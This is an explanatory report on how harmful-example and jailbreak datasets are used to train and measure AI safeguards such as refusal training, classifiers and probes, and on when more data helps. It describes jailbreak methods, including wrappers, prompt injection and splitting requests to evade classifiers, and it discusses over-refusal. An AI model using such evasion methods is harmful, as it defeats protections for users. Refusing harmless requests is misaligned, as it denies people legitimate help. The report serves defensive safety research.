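# When collecting more harmful examples weakens rather than strengthens AI safeguards

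## What harmful-example datasets contain and how safeguards use them

AI companies and researchers collect requests that a model should not help with, such as requests for weapons instructions or help with fraud, and use them to build and test safeguards. A *safeguard* is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. The collections also include *jailbreaks*, which are inputs written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent, and often the answers that models gave. Each record in a collection is a *harmful example*. Much of the material comes from *red teaming*, which means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave.

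Training a safeguard on more examples of an attack usually helps it catch that attack more often, but the added examples can also leave the defender worse off. The safeguard may learn to recognise the phrasing of familiar attacks instead of the harm behind them, or start blocking harmless users. Someone may have planted sabotaged records in the dataset. If the dataset leaks or its owner publishes it, attackers can study it or train on it. How likely each of these problems is depends on what the records contain and which safeguard is trained on them.

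### The parts of a record

A complete record has four parts. The *request* is the harmful thing someone wants. The *attack wrapper* is text added around the request, or a transformation of it, meant to get it past a safeguard, such as a role-play scenario or an encoding. The *harmful answer* is what a model gave in response, and the *label* is someone's judgement about the other parts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe nearly the same structure in symbols. A transformation $\tau$ turns a base prompt $P$ into a new prompt $P' = \tau(P)$. The model $L$ returns a response $R = L(P')$. A judge $J$, either a person or a program, examines $R$ and $P$ and outputs 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A plain harmful request is the special case in which $\tau$ leaves $P$ unchanged.

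Few datasets hold all four parts. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled JailbreakDB from earlier collections. It has columns for the prompt, whether it is a jailbreak attempt, its source, and whether the request is wrapped or raw, but none for answers. The AI company Anthropic released entire conversations, including model answers, with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The data include the attacker's own rating of success from 0 to 4 and an automatic harmlessness score. The training set of *WildGuard* (2024), an open moderation tool, contains 48,783 prompts without answers and 37,976 with them.

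Labels cause trouble because they record different things in different datasets. WildGuard's data has separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused. A model can open with a refusal and then comply, so "refused" and "harmful response" can both be true of one record. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-judged these labels under a single rubric and attributed many of the disagreements to this kind of mismatch rather than to careless annotation. People also disagree about the basic facts of a case. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to re-rate 1,000 attacks, agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would give. Reducing the five-point rating to a yes or no raised agreement only to 0.49.

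The parts that a developer needs depend on the purpose.

| Use | Request and wrapper | Harmful answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | No; a written refusal takes its place | Only to choose which requests to refuse |
| Training on preferences | Yes | Yes, paired with a less harmful one | Which answer is worse |
| Classifier for requests | Yes | No | Is the request harmful? |
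| Classifier for answers | Helpful as context | Yes | Is the answer harmful? |
| Probe | Yes | Only if the probe monitors answers | Is the request or exchange harmful? |
| Testing a safeguard | Yes | No; the tested model writes a new one | A judge supplies a new one |

### How each safeguard learns

*Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, mixes them with ordinary requests and helpful answers, and trains on the lot. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the usual objective:

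$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the target answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each next piece of text. Lowering $\mathcal{L}$ makes the target answer more probable, whether it is a recipe or a refusal. The formula has no term for harm, so the model has to learn from the examples which requests to refuse. It can learn the wrong distinction, which is one source of *over-refusal*, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

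The amount of safety data needed can be small. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which draws on earlier experiments, a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. After training on conventional refusals with explanations, their Llama-3.1-8B model complied with 2% of plain harmful requests in each of two test sets. The same model did worse on disguised requests, averaging 21% on four jailbreak-style benchmarks, where lower is also better.

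Some training does need harmful answers. Ganguli and colleagues showed each red-teamer two possible replies at every turn and asked which was more harmful. They used those choices to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness. One safeguard generated sixteen replies and kept the ones with the best scores. Another used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write replies that score well.

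A *safety classifier*, or guard model, is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and scores how harmful it is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The classifier's training examples need not come from real attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers, both trained on synthetic text based on a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content. The system's developers also used large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

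Judging an answer separately from its request was a weakness, since some answers look harmless until one reads the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a classifier that reads both together. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. The newer rate is about half the older one, though this comparison is imprecise because it relies on only two vulnerabilities in the newer design. The practical lesson for dataset builders is to keep each answer with its request.

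A *probe* is a much smaller classifier. It reads the internal activations of the monitored model, the numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes text, so it adds almost no cost. In its simplest form it computes

$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

where $\psi$ is the list of activations, $W$ holds one learned weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training consists of running labelled examples through the monitored model, recording the activations, and adjusting $W$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained a probe of this kind with 3,584 weights on a model of seven billion parameters. Activations differ from model to model, so each new model needs a probe of its own.

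Wu and Wei also had to decide what their jailbreak label meant. They paired a harmful request with a harmless one that shared most of its words, say one about counterfeit banknotes and one about stage money, and put both inside the same jailbreak wrapper. The label depends only on the request, so a harmless question inside the wrapper counts as harmless, and the probe can't use the wrapper's presence to tell the two apart.

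*PGuard* (2026) calls safeguards that read the protected model's own signals "native" and separate guard models "external". Deployed systems can combine the two. In the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which uses a probe and an external classifier together.

### Measuring a safeguard

Suppose a classifier scores nine requests from 0 to 1. Four are jailbreaks, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are harmless, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The developer blocks everything above 0.5.

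The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. One jailbreak in four gets past the classifier, so the rate is 25% if the model answers it. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly flags. Here it is one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lets a second jailbreak through, and the attack success rate rises to 50%.

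*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on the threshold. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC as the probe's error, which would be 0.15 here.

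A chatbot safeguard can have a decent AUROC and still block a fifth of harmless requests, which users would not tolerate. In a trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At rates that low, only the strictest thresholds matter, and two classifiers with the same AUROC can perform very differently at those thresholds. Developers normally set the threshold using examples kept out of training, as in *PGuard*.

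Attack success rates need even more care. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each one as an estimate that depends on the choice of requests, the attack conditions and the judge. A method that gets many tries at each request and counts its best one will score higher than a method that gets a single try, even if neither is better at jailbreaking. The judging alone can also change the result. Hong and colleagues ran the same automated judge twice over the same saved outputs from one attack method. When they gave the judge the full jailbreak prompt, it marked between 83% and 94% of the outputs as harmful, depending on which helper model had taken part in the attack. When they gave it the original request instead, the range was 3% to 18%.

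### How much data there is

The dataset Anthropic released in 2022 contains 38,961 attacks, each a conversation. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to write them between November 2021 and June 2022, and considered the result an order of magnitude larger than a similar earlier collection. The total overstates the variety, because about 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused one template many times, which let them earn more per hour. The released data also contains no role-play attacks, although the team knew from informal testing by staff that these worked.

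*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviews 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024 alone. Its broad definition of safety covers social bias and moral values as well as harmful requests. The largest dataset has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions, which are built from a survey of people's values and unrelated to jailbreaks. The smallest has 40 hand-written prompts. The review includes 13 datasets since August 2023 that were designed to break through a model's safety training.

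Of the 144 datasets, 112 were intended for evaluation only, although developers can still train on any that are public. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. Developers of leading models publicly reported using few of these datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that developers reported safety results for 16 of 29 model releases. Eleven of those 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed private data, and three of the 29 included results on Anthropic's 2022 attacks.

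Collections have kept growing since. JailbreakDB holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, along with 1,094,122 harmless ones. Wu and Wei used 261 wrappers to build a jailbreak dataset of up to a million labelled examples. According to *TRACE* (2026), training sets for guard models have also grown, from 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard in 2025 and 2.80 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026.

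The largest figure comes from public competitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports 8.5 million red-teaming conversations from 19 challenges since September 2024, across 147 models. That is more than 200 times the size of Anthropic's release. Most attempts fail. In the November 2026 challenge, participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, an attack success rate of 2.8% per message, although 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (about 26%) broke a model at least once.

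### Three quantities to keep apart

The number of records in a dataset measures the effort spent collecting it. Deciding whether to add more requires knowing three other things, which a single "robustness" score tends to conflate.

*Success against known attacks* is how well the safeguard stops jailbreaks like those in the collection. It is the easiest to measure, because the developer can set aside some of the records and test on them.

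*Success against new attacks* is how well the safeguard stops jailbreaks that use ideas not found in the collection. Examples held out from the same collection cannot measure this. If Anthropic's team had tested only on samples from its 2022 dataset, the role-play attacks would not have appeared in the results.

Tests of a safeguard don't measure how much its data would help an attacker. Before releasing their dataset, Ganguli and colleagues wrote down the arguments for and against doing so. The data could help others build classifiers and study how attacks work, but it could also be used to train deliberately harmful models or expose weaknesses in systems already in use. They judged that the benefits were greater and released it, while noting that they had made the decision largely alone.

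A dataset's size, its benefit to safeguards and its usefulness to attackers need not increase together. Ten thousand rewordings of one familiar jailbreak could help a safeguard stop known attacks but not new ones. A single unpatched jailbreak could be more useful to an attacker than all ten thousand.

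## Deciding how many examples to collect

The most precise case for collecting more examples comes from probes. Wu and Wei fitted two formulas to hundreds of measurements to predict how well a probe will perform on a given model with a given number of labelled examples, before anyone pays for the labels. In both formulas, every extra label lowers the error, if only slightly. A developer can also use them to see how quickly the gains shrink.

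### The probe experiment

Wu and Wei tried 26 public datasets, but these could not settle the question because many were too easy. On the 14 where they could test this, a crude classifier that looks only at which words occur reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of those 14, their own probe reached 0.90 after 32 labels, which left too little room for improvement to show how much ten thousand more examples would help.

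They therefore built six datasets with up to a million labels each, all from pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels. In one task the probe distinguishes true statements from false ones, in another it detects an assistant agreeing with a false claim (sycophancy), and in a third it judges whether content violates a given policy clause. In the other three it judges whether a request is harmful. The request stands alone in one task, is placed inside a jailbreak wrapper in another, and in the last appears in material that an AI agent reads, such as an e-mail (prompt injection).

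Wu and Wei tested probes on 20 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, from five open families and ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model and task, they trained probes at ten dataset sizes between 32 and a million labels, three times at each size, and scored them on 36,000 test examples. They used two designs. The small probe reads one layer of the model at the last token of the prompt. The large probe, which Cunningham and colleagues developed, reads every layer at every token. The results below are for the large probe unless stated otherwise.

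### Two formulas for probe error

Probe error is 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. The size law describes the lowest error a model allows:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$E(N)$ is the floor, the error that remains when labels are plentiful, for a monitored model with $N$ billion parameters. $A$ is the floor for a one-billion-parameter model, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the floor drops as models grow. For true and false statements on the Qwen2.5 family, the fit gave $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$, so doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86.

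The label law adds the number of training labels, $D$:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The term $0.5 - E(N)$ is the distance from guessing to the floor, which is the most that labels can improve on guessing. The fraction is the share of that distance that remains. It equals 1 with no labels, falls to one half when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$, and approaches 0 as labels accumulate. $B$ is a constant fitted to the data, 3,400 here. Because $D$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance.

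For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error floor is $0.15 \times 7^{-0.22}$, or about 0.098, so labels can remove at most 0.402 of error. Removing half of that takes $3{,}400/\sqrt{7}$, or about 1,290 labels. With 10,000 labels, the fraction of removable error that remains is $3{,}400/(3{,}400 + 26{,}458) = 0.114$, and the total error is $0.098 + 0.402 \times 0.114 = 0.144$. The rest of this table is calculated the same way.

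| Labels | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 14 billion | Error, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.282 | 0.185 |
| 10,000 | 0.144 | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.088 | 0.060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.059 |

For the 7-billion model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels lowers the error by 0.18. The next 90,000 labels lower it by 0.04, and the 900,000 after that by less than 0.005. Well past the half-way point, the gap between the error and the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of labels, so ten times as many labels remove about nine-tenths of a gap that is already small.

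The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, compared with the roughly 8,600 its formula predicts, and it never reached 0.10 even with a million. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.15 with only 8,500. Across this family, the label law is typically off by 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst. That is accurate enough for a developer to decide whether to plan for 10,000 labels or a million, but not to choose between 10,000 and 15,000.

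### When a larger model is the better buy

If the target error is below the floor, no number of labels will be enough to reach it. The measurements below show how much this depends on the task. Each is the approximate number of labels a Qwen2.5 model needed to reduce its error to 0.10.

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 920 | 460 | 350 | 120 |
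| Harmful request in a prompt injection | 8,200 | 5,300 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak wrapper | Not reached | 96,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| Content that violates a policy clause | 220,000 | 150,000 | 110,000 | 88,000 |

The requests in the top three rows come largely from the same pool. A probe on the 7-billion-parameter model learned to recognise plain requests with fewer than a thousand labels, but a million labels were not enough when the same sort of request was inside a jailbreak wrapper. Someone who used results on plain requests to decide how large a jailbreak dataset should be would collect far too few examples.

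Where both routes can reach the target, Wu and Wei multiply parameters by labels to estimate roughly how much computing each needs to pass the training examples through the model. In their worked case, a team has 10,000 labels, an error of 0.14 on the 7-billion-parameter model, and a target of 0.13. According to the laws, the 7-billion model would need 14,900 labels to reach the target and the 14-billion model would need 7,230. The computing estimates are about 113,000 and 107,000, so the larger model needs slightly less, which is consistent with the measurements. These estimates leave out the price of labelling. The same labelled texts can serve both models, so the team would have to buy 4,900 more labels to keep the smaller model and none to switch to the larger one.

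Wu and Wei then tested 45 cases in which one option cost at least twice as much as the other. Following the laws led to the cheaper option in 33 of them. A simpler rule, to add labels until the curve flattens and then change models, did so in 26.

Safety teams have limited control over this choice. $N$ is the size of the model that the probe monitors, and a company picks that model for what it can do for users and what it costs to run. The company will rarely double the model's size just to improve a probe. The floor is still useful to the safety team because it shows when to stop buying labels and spend the money on another safeguard.

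The amount of data also affects which probe to use. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the small probe was better below about 9,100 labels and the large one was better above that. A team that collects ten times as many examples but keeps its old probe could miss much of the benefit.

### How far to trust the probe laws

To check the laws, Wu and Wei fitted them on the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. With the maximum number of labels, the prediction fell within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Those figures are for the error floor, but someone deciding how many labels to buy needs the whole curve. Across all label counts, only 47% of predictions came within 0.02. When Wu and Wei fitted the laws on up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error at a million, 52% of predictions came within 0.02.

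The constants also have to be fitted separately for each model family and task. Doubling model size cut the floor by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but only 7% in Ministral-3. $B$ ranged from about 400 to 3,400, so the 3,400 used above is at the slow end of the range.

The size law fitted policy violations worst, with an average prediction error of 0.016, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other five tasks. Wu and Wei suspect noisy labels, because that dataset mixes human votes, category lists and language model judgments. This explanation is plausible but untested. Label noise can't account for all of the poor fits, because the label law had errors at least as large on bare harmful requests and on prompt injections, whose labels come from how the pairs were built.

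When Wu and Wei applied the small probe to the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, the laws fitted on base models overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. A developer who used the base-model constants when deploying one of these assistants would have bought more labels than it needed.

The laws fit nearly as well when AUROC is replaced by the share of harmful cases missed at a false-positive rate of 1%. That measure is closer to how a developer runs a safeguard, so the use of AUROC is less of a concern.

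### Constitutional Classifiers and varied training data

For text classifiers, the strongest evidence for more data comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues describe a safeguard built at Anthropic. They generate training data from a constitution rather than from collected attacks. The constitution lists harmful categories, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A model with no refusal training writes requests for every category and then answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would mislead the classifier.

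The developers then apply *augmentations*, which are automatic changes to a text's form that keep its meaning. These include translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of them, so one request can yield many training examples. The developers add the ordinary harmless text and fine-tune a language model for each of the two classifiers.

The answer classifier scores the text as the assistant writes it, so the system can stop partway through. Its training objective is

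$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

where $y$ is the label of the complete answer and $t_{1:T'}$ is the part written so far. The sum penalises the classifier at every position where its prediction differs from the final label. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps it practised at ordinary text prediction, which steadies the training.

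Sharma and colleagues opened a prototype to outside red-teamers, about 183 of whom took part actively. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. For a later version aimed only at chemical weapons, the developers added more training data, more augmentations and a much longer list of harmless categories. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded against this version less than 5% of the time, versus 86% for the same assistant without classifiers. Because the developers changed so many things at once, these results don't show how much the extra data contributed.

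Sharma and colleagues varied one factor at a time in separate experiments. Classifiers trained on larger fractions of the data were substantially better at detection. Detection also rose consistently with classifier size across five sizes trained on the same data, and it generally rose with the number of augmentations. They measured detection at a fixed false-positive rate, so classifiers trained on more data could not score higher simply by blocking more.

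Part of the evaluation used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations that the training augmentations did not include. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to beat classifiers. Larger request classifiers had a smaller performance gap between familiar and held-out attempts. This is better evidence than a random split would give, but every attempt pursued one of ten chemical-weapons questions, and the techniques were new only to the request classifier. The answer classifier checks the assistant's answers, which may look much the same whichever technique produced them. It did better on the held-out attempts, perhaps because those jailbreaks damaged the answers and made them look odd.

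The synthetic text spans many topics, languages and disguises, so using a larger share of it adds variety as well as records. Adding reworded copies of one attack may not have the same result.

Adding more sources of examples did not always help. Sharma and colleagues write that low-quality attack examples may make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated jailbreak works on a model without safeguards. Attacks written by an automated red-teaming system improved the prototype, but the developers left that data out of the later version because, in preliminary experiments, its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisier.

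### Refusal training levels off much earlier

In refusal training, about a thousand examples provide most of the measured benefit. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes training a Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 safety records. The share of unsafe answers was 2.75% with 600 records, 1.00% with 1,000, and 0.70% with both 1,600 and 1,800. The paper treats 1,000 as the point of convergence, though the next 600 records reduced the remaining unsafe answers by 30%. Whether that reduction justifies collecting the extra records depends on how harmful those answers are.

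Other experiments give similar results. For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and finds that about 1,000 are enough, with harmless examples mixed in to limit over-refusal. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies models that process each piece of text with only a few of their many sub-networks. Training these models on a quarter to a half of the available successful jailbreaks usually worked about as well as training on all of them, though results fluctuated somewhat under attacks that rely on persuasion.

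Past the plateau, extra examples can have drawbacks. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that as the number of safety examples grows, safety gains shrink and over-refusal rises noticeably. The clearest negative result is in *DataRx* (2026), which studies safety examples mixed into training on school mathematics. A small number of examples from the Aegis safety dataset sharply reduced attack success, but increasing their share sometimes raised it again. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to these examples because they covered too few kinds of risk.

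Refusal training may need so few examples because a pretrained model has probably already learned a good deal about what is harmful, and the examples mainly teach it to refuse. Alternatively, more examples may keep making the model safer after the tests can no longer detect the improvement. Once a model gives unsafe answers 0.70% of the time, a test has very little left to measure, but disguised requests can still succeed far more often, as they did against the model that Kim and Kim trained on 256 safety examples.

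Results on a harder test fit the second explanation. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model against an attack that discourages refusals. The attack's success rate kept falling as they added pairs, starting from only 100. Pairs filtered for a clear contrast between the two answers gave better results than the original pairs. Above 200 pairs, they ran each setting only once, so small differences in that range mean little. They also tried three methods of steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, and two of them gained little from more data.

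The gains from safety data are also easy to lose. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their DPO-trained models on harmless instructions, the success rate of one jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, averaged over three models. A developer planning further training would do better to keep some of the budget for repeating the safety tests afterwards than to spend it all on a larger safety set.

### Guard models give mixed results

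Evidence on guard models outside Anthropic is mixed. *PSRT* (2025) describes a way to speed up guard models that reason before giving a verdict. Training sets of 2,500 to 5,000 examples were enough, and going up to 40,000 brought no significant improvement on four test sets. Those experiments taught a shortcut to existing guard models, so they are weaker evidence of how much data it takes to build a guard from scratch.

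*TRACE* includes a comparison that favours more data. Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, but YuFeng-XGuard was trained on more than twice as many examples and consistently scored higher on both reasoning traces and final answers. *TRACE* calls the comparison suggestive because the two models may also differ in data quality, labelling methods and training settings.

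A larger guard model is not reliably better either. *UniGuard* (2026) describes how to train guard models for safety tasks in unfamiliar formats. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters did only marginally better than one with 0.6 billion, and the paper concludes that the structure of the training data mattered more than model size. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), smaller models beat larger ones in two families. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion.

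These results don't contradict the probe laws, because $N$ in those laws is the size of the monitored model, not the safeguard. They are harder to reconcile with the steady gains from larger classifiers at Anthropic. The most likely reason for the difference is that Sharma and colleagues held the training data fixed, whereas publicly released guard models of different sizes can differ in other ways too.

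Because the evidence is mixed, a developer is better off measuring how many examples their own safeguard needs than relying on someone else's figure. The cheapest way is to train the safeguard on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the existing data, then plot the test error against the number of examples. If the error is still falling when all the data is used, more of the same data will probably help. If it has leveled off, the developer should first check that the test isn't too easy, for example by seeing whether a word-counting classifier can pass it.

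### What a learning curve leaves out

Wu and Wei split their jailbreak data by request, so a probe is never trained on the requests used to test it. It can still be trained on the same wrappers, because the training and test sets draw on the same pool of 261. A million labels spread over that pool come to about 3,800 per wrapper. Two million would give about 7,700 per wrapper but add no new wrappers.

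The label law therefore estimates the gain from another hundred thousand examples of the same kind, but not the gain from a new *attack family*, a group of jailbreaks that rely on an idea the collection does not contain. Measuring that gain requires a held-out family test, in which developers keep a whole family out of training and test on it. The curve for true and false statements is somewhat closer to such a test, because Wu and Wei held out entire kinds of fact, such as who is married to whom.

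A scaling curve can miss improvements that come from changing what a classifier reads. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. One spread a harmful request across harmless-looking material, and the other disguised the answer so that it made little sense without the request. The team responded by letting a standard request classifier read the assistant's answer as well, which required no special training but increased the computation used by the safeguards by about 50%. A scaling curve for the older answer classifier could not have revealed this fix, since every point on it came from a classifier that never saw the request.

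## Choosing how strong the training attacks should be

The learning curves above apply when a developer collects examples of attacks and trains on them. In *adversarial training*, the developer generates attacks against the model during training and has to decide how strong they may be, which affects how much data to collect. In some simple mathematical models, extra examples improve a classifier trained against weak attacks but make one trained against strong attacks worse on ordinary inputs.

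### Training against the worst permitted change

Adversarial training fits the model to the most damaging permitted version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example (a list of numbers), $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ is larger for worse predictions. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ that moves each number in the example by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to do well despite that change. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and increasing it makes the attack stronger.

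For a large network, developers can only approximate the inner step. They usually start from a small random change, adjust it in the direction that raises the loss, and bring it back within the limit whenever it exceeds it. They then update the model on the result and repeat. Most of the theory comes from image classification, where the limit has a clear meaning. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a standard setup in which the attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

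### Robust learning can need far more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved a result that favours collecting more data. They studied two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, where each point is a list of $d$ numbers. Any single number is only weak evidence of the class, but all $d$ together are enough to identify it. In the setting they chose, one labelled example is enough, with high probability, to train a classifier that errs on at most 1% of unattacked points.

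Reaching the same 1% error under attack takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a constant, unless the attack is tiny. With many fewer, no learning method does much better than guessing. For a fixed attack size, raising $d$ from 10,000 numbers per example to a million raises the requirement roughly tenfold. The attack can be simple, because the proof uses a single fixed change for each class.

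Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar shortage in experiments. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, learned to classify its attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it got around 90% right. The MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, so rounding each pixel to black or white undoes many small attacks, and adding that step to the model greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. If a developer can remove whatever the attacker can change, doing so may be cheaper than collecting more data.

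### When more data lowers ordinary accuracy

Two papers from 2020 studied how extra data affects a robust classifier's performance on unattacked inputs. A case with a single feature shows the mechanism.

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the feature $x$ equal $y$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 2$, so the signal $\mu$ is 1. The classifier multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$ between −1 and 1. Its score on an example is $ywx$, and its loss is $-ywx$.

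An attacker who can move $x$ by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w|$. If $u$ is the average of $yx$ over the training examples, the average score under attack is

$$wu - \varepsilon|w|$$

When $u$ is positive, a positive weight $w$ gives $w(u-\varepsilon)$, so the best weight is 1 if $u$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The same reasoning applies to negative averages, so robust training keeps the feature only if $|u| > \varepsilon$.

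Across random training sets of size $n$, $u$ follows a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$. The expected score on new, unattacked data is the probability that $u > \varepsilon$ minus the probability that $u < -\varepsilon$. With 16 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, those probabilities are 0.841 and 0.001, so the expected score is 0.84.

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Trained against attacks of 0.5 | Trained against attacks of 1.5 |
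|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

As the sample grows, $u$ settles near 1. That is well above the threshold for attacks of 0.5, so more data helps. With attacks of 1.5, the threshold is higher than 1, and more data eventually hurts. A small sample sometimes produces an average above 1.5 by luck, and the classifier then keeps a feature that is useful on ordinary data. A large sample almost never does, because more data makes it clearer that the feature can't be trusted under attack, and training discards it. With these stronger attacks, the score peaks at 0.32 with two examples and then falls.

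Training still works as the formula specifies. The expected score *under* attacks of 1.5 rises from −0.46 with one example to −0.08 with 16 and −0.01 with 64. An attack that strong can turn an average positive example, at +1, into −0.5, so the best defence is to ignore $x$ altogether, which leaves the classifier almost unaffected by attacks but useless for classification.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied how far a robust model's performance on unattacked data falls behind that of an ordinary one. In the table, attacks of size 0.5 produce a gap of 0.01 with one example, 0.11 with 16 and 0.02 with 64. Both models improve throughout, but the ordinary one improves sooner. Chen and colleagues proved that, in the setting they studied, the gap grows and then shrinks whenever the attack is smaller than the signal. As the attack size approaches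 that of the signal, the number of examples needed before the gap starts to shrink can become arbitrarily large. When the attack is larger than the signal, the gap grows with every example.

### Weak, medium and strong attacks

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) directly studied the robust model's loss on unattacked data. Their main theorem describes three regimes. Against a weak adversary, with $\varepsilon$ well below the signal, every extra example lowers the loss. Against a medium adversary, with $\varepsilon$ just below the signal, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as examples are added. Against a strong adversary, with $\varepsilon$ at or above the signal, more data raises the loss after at most a short initial improvement.

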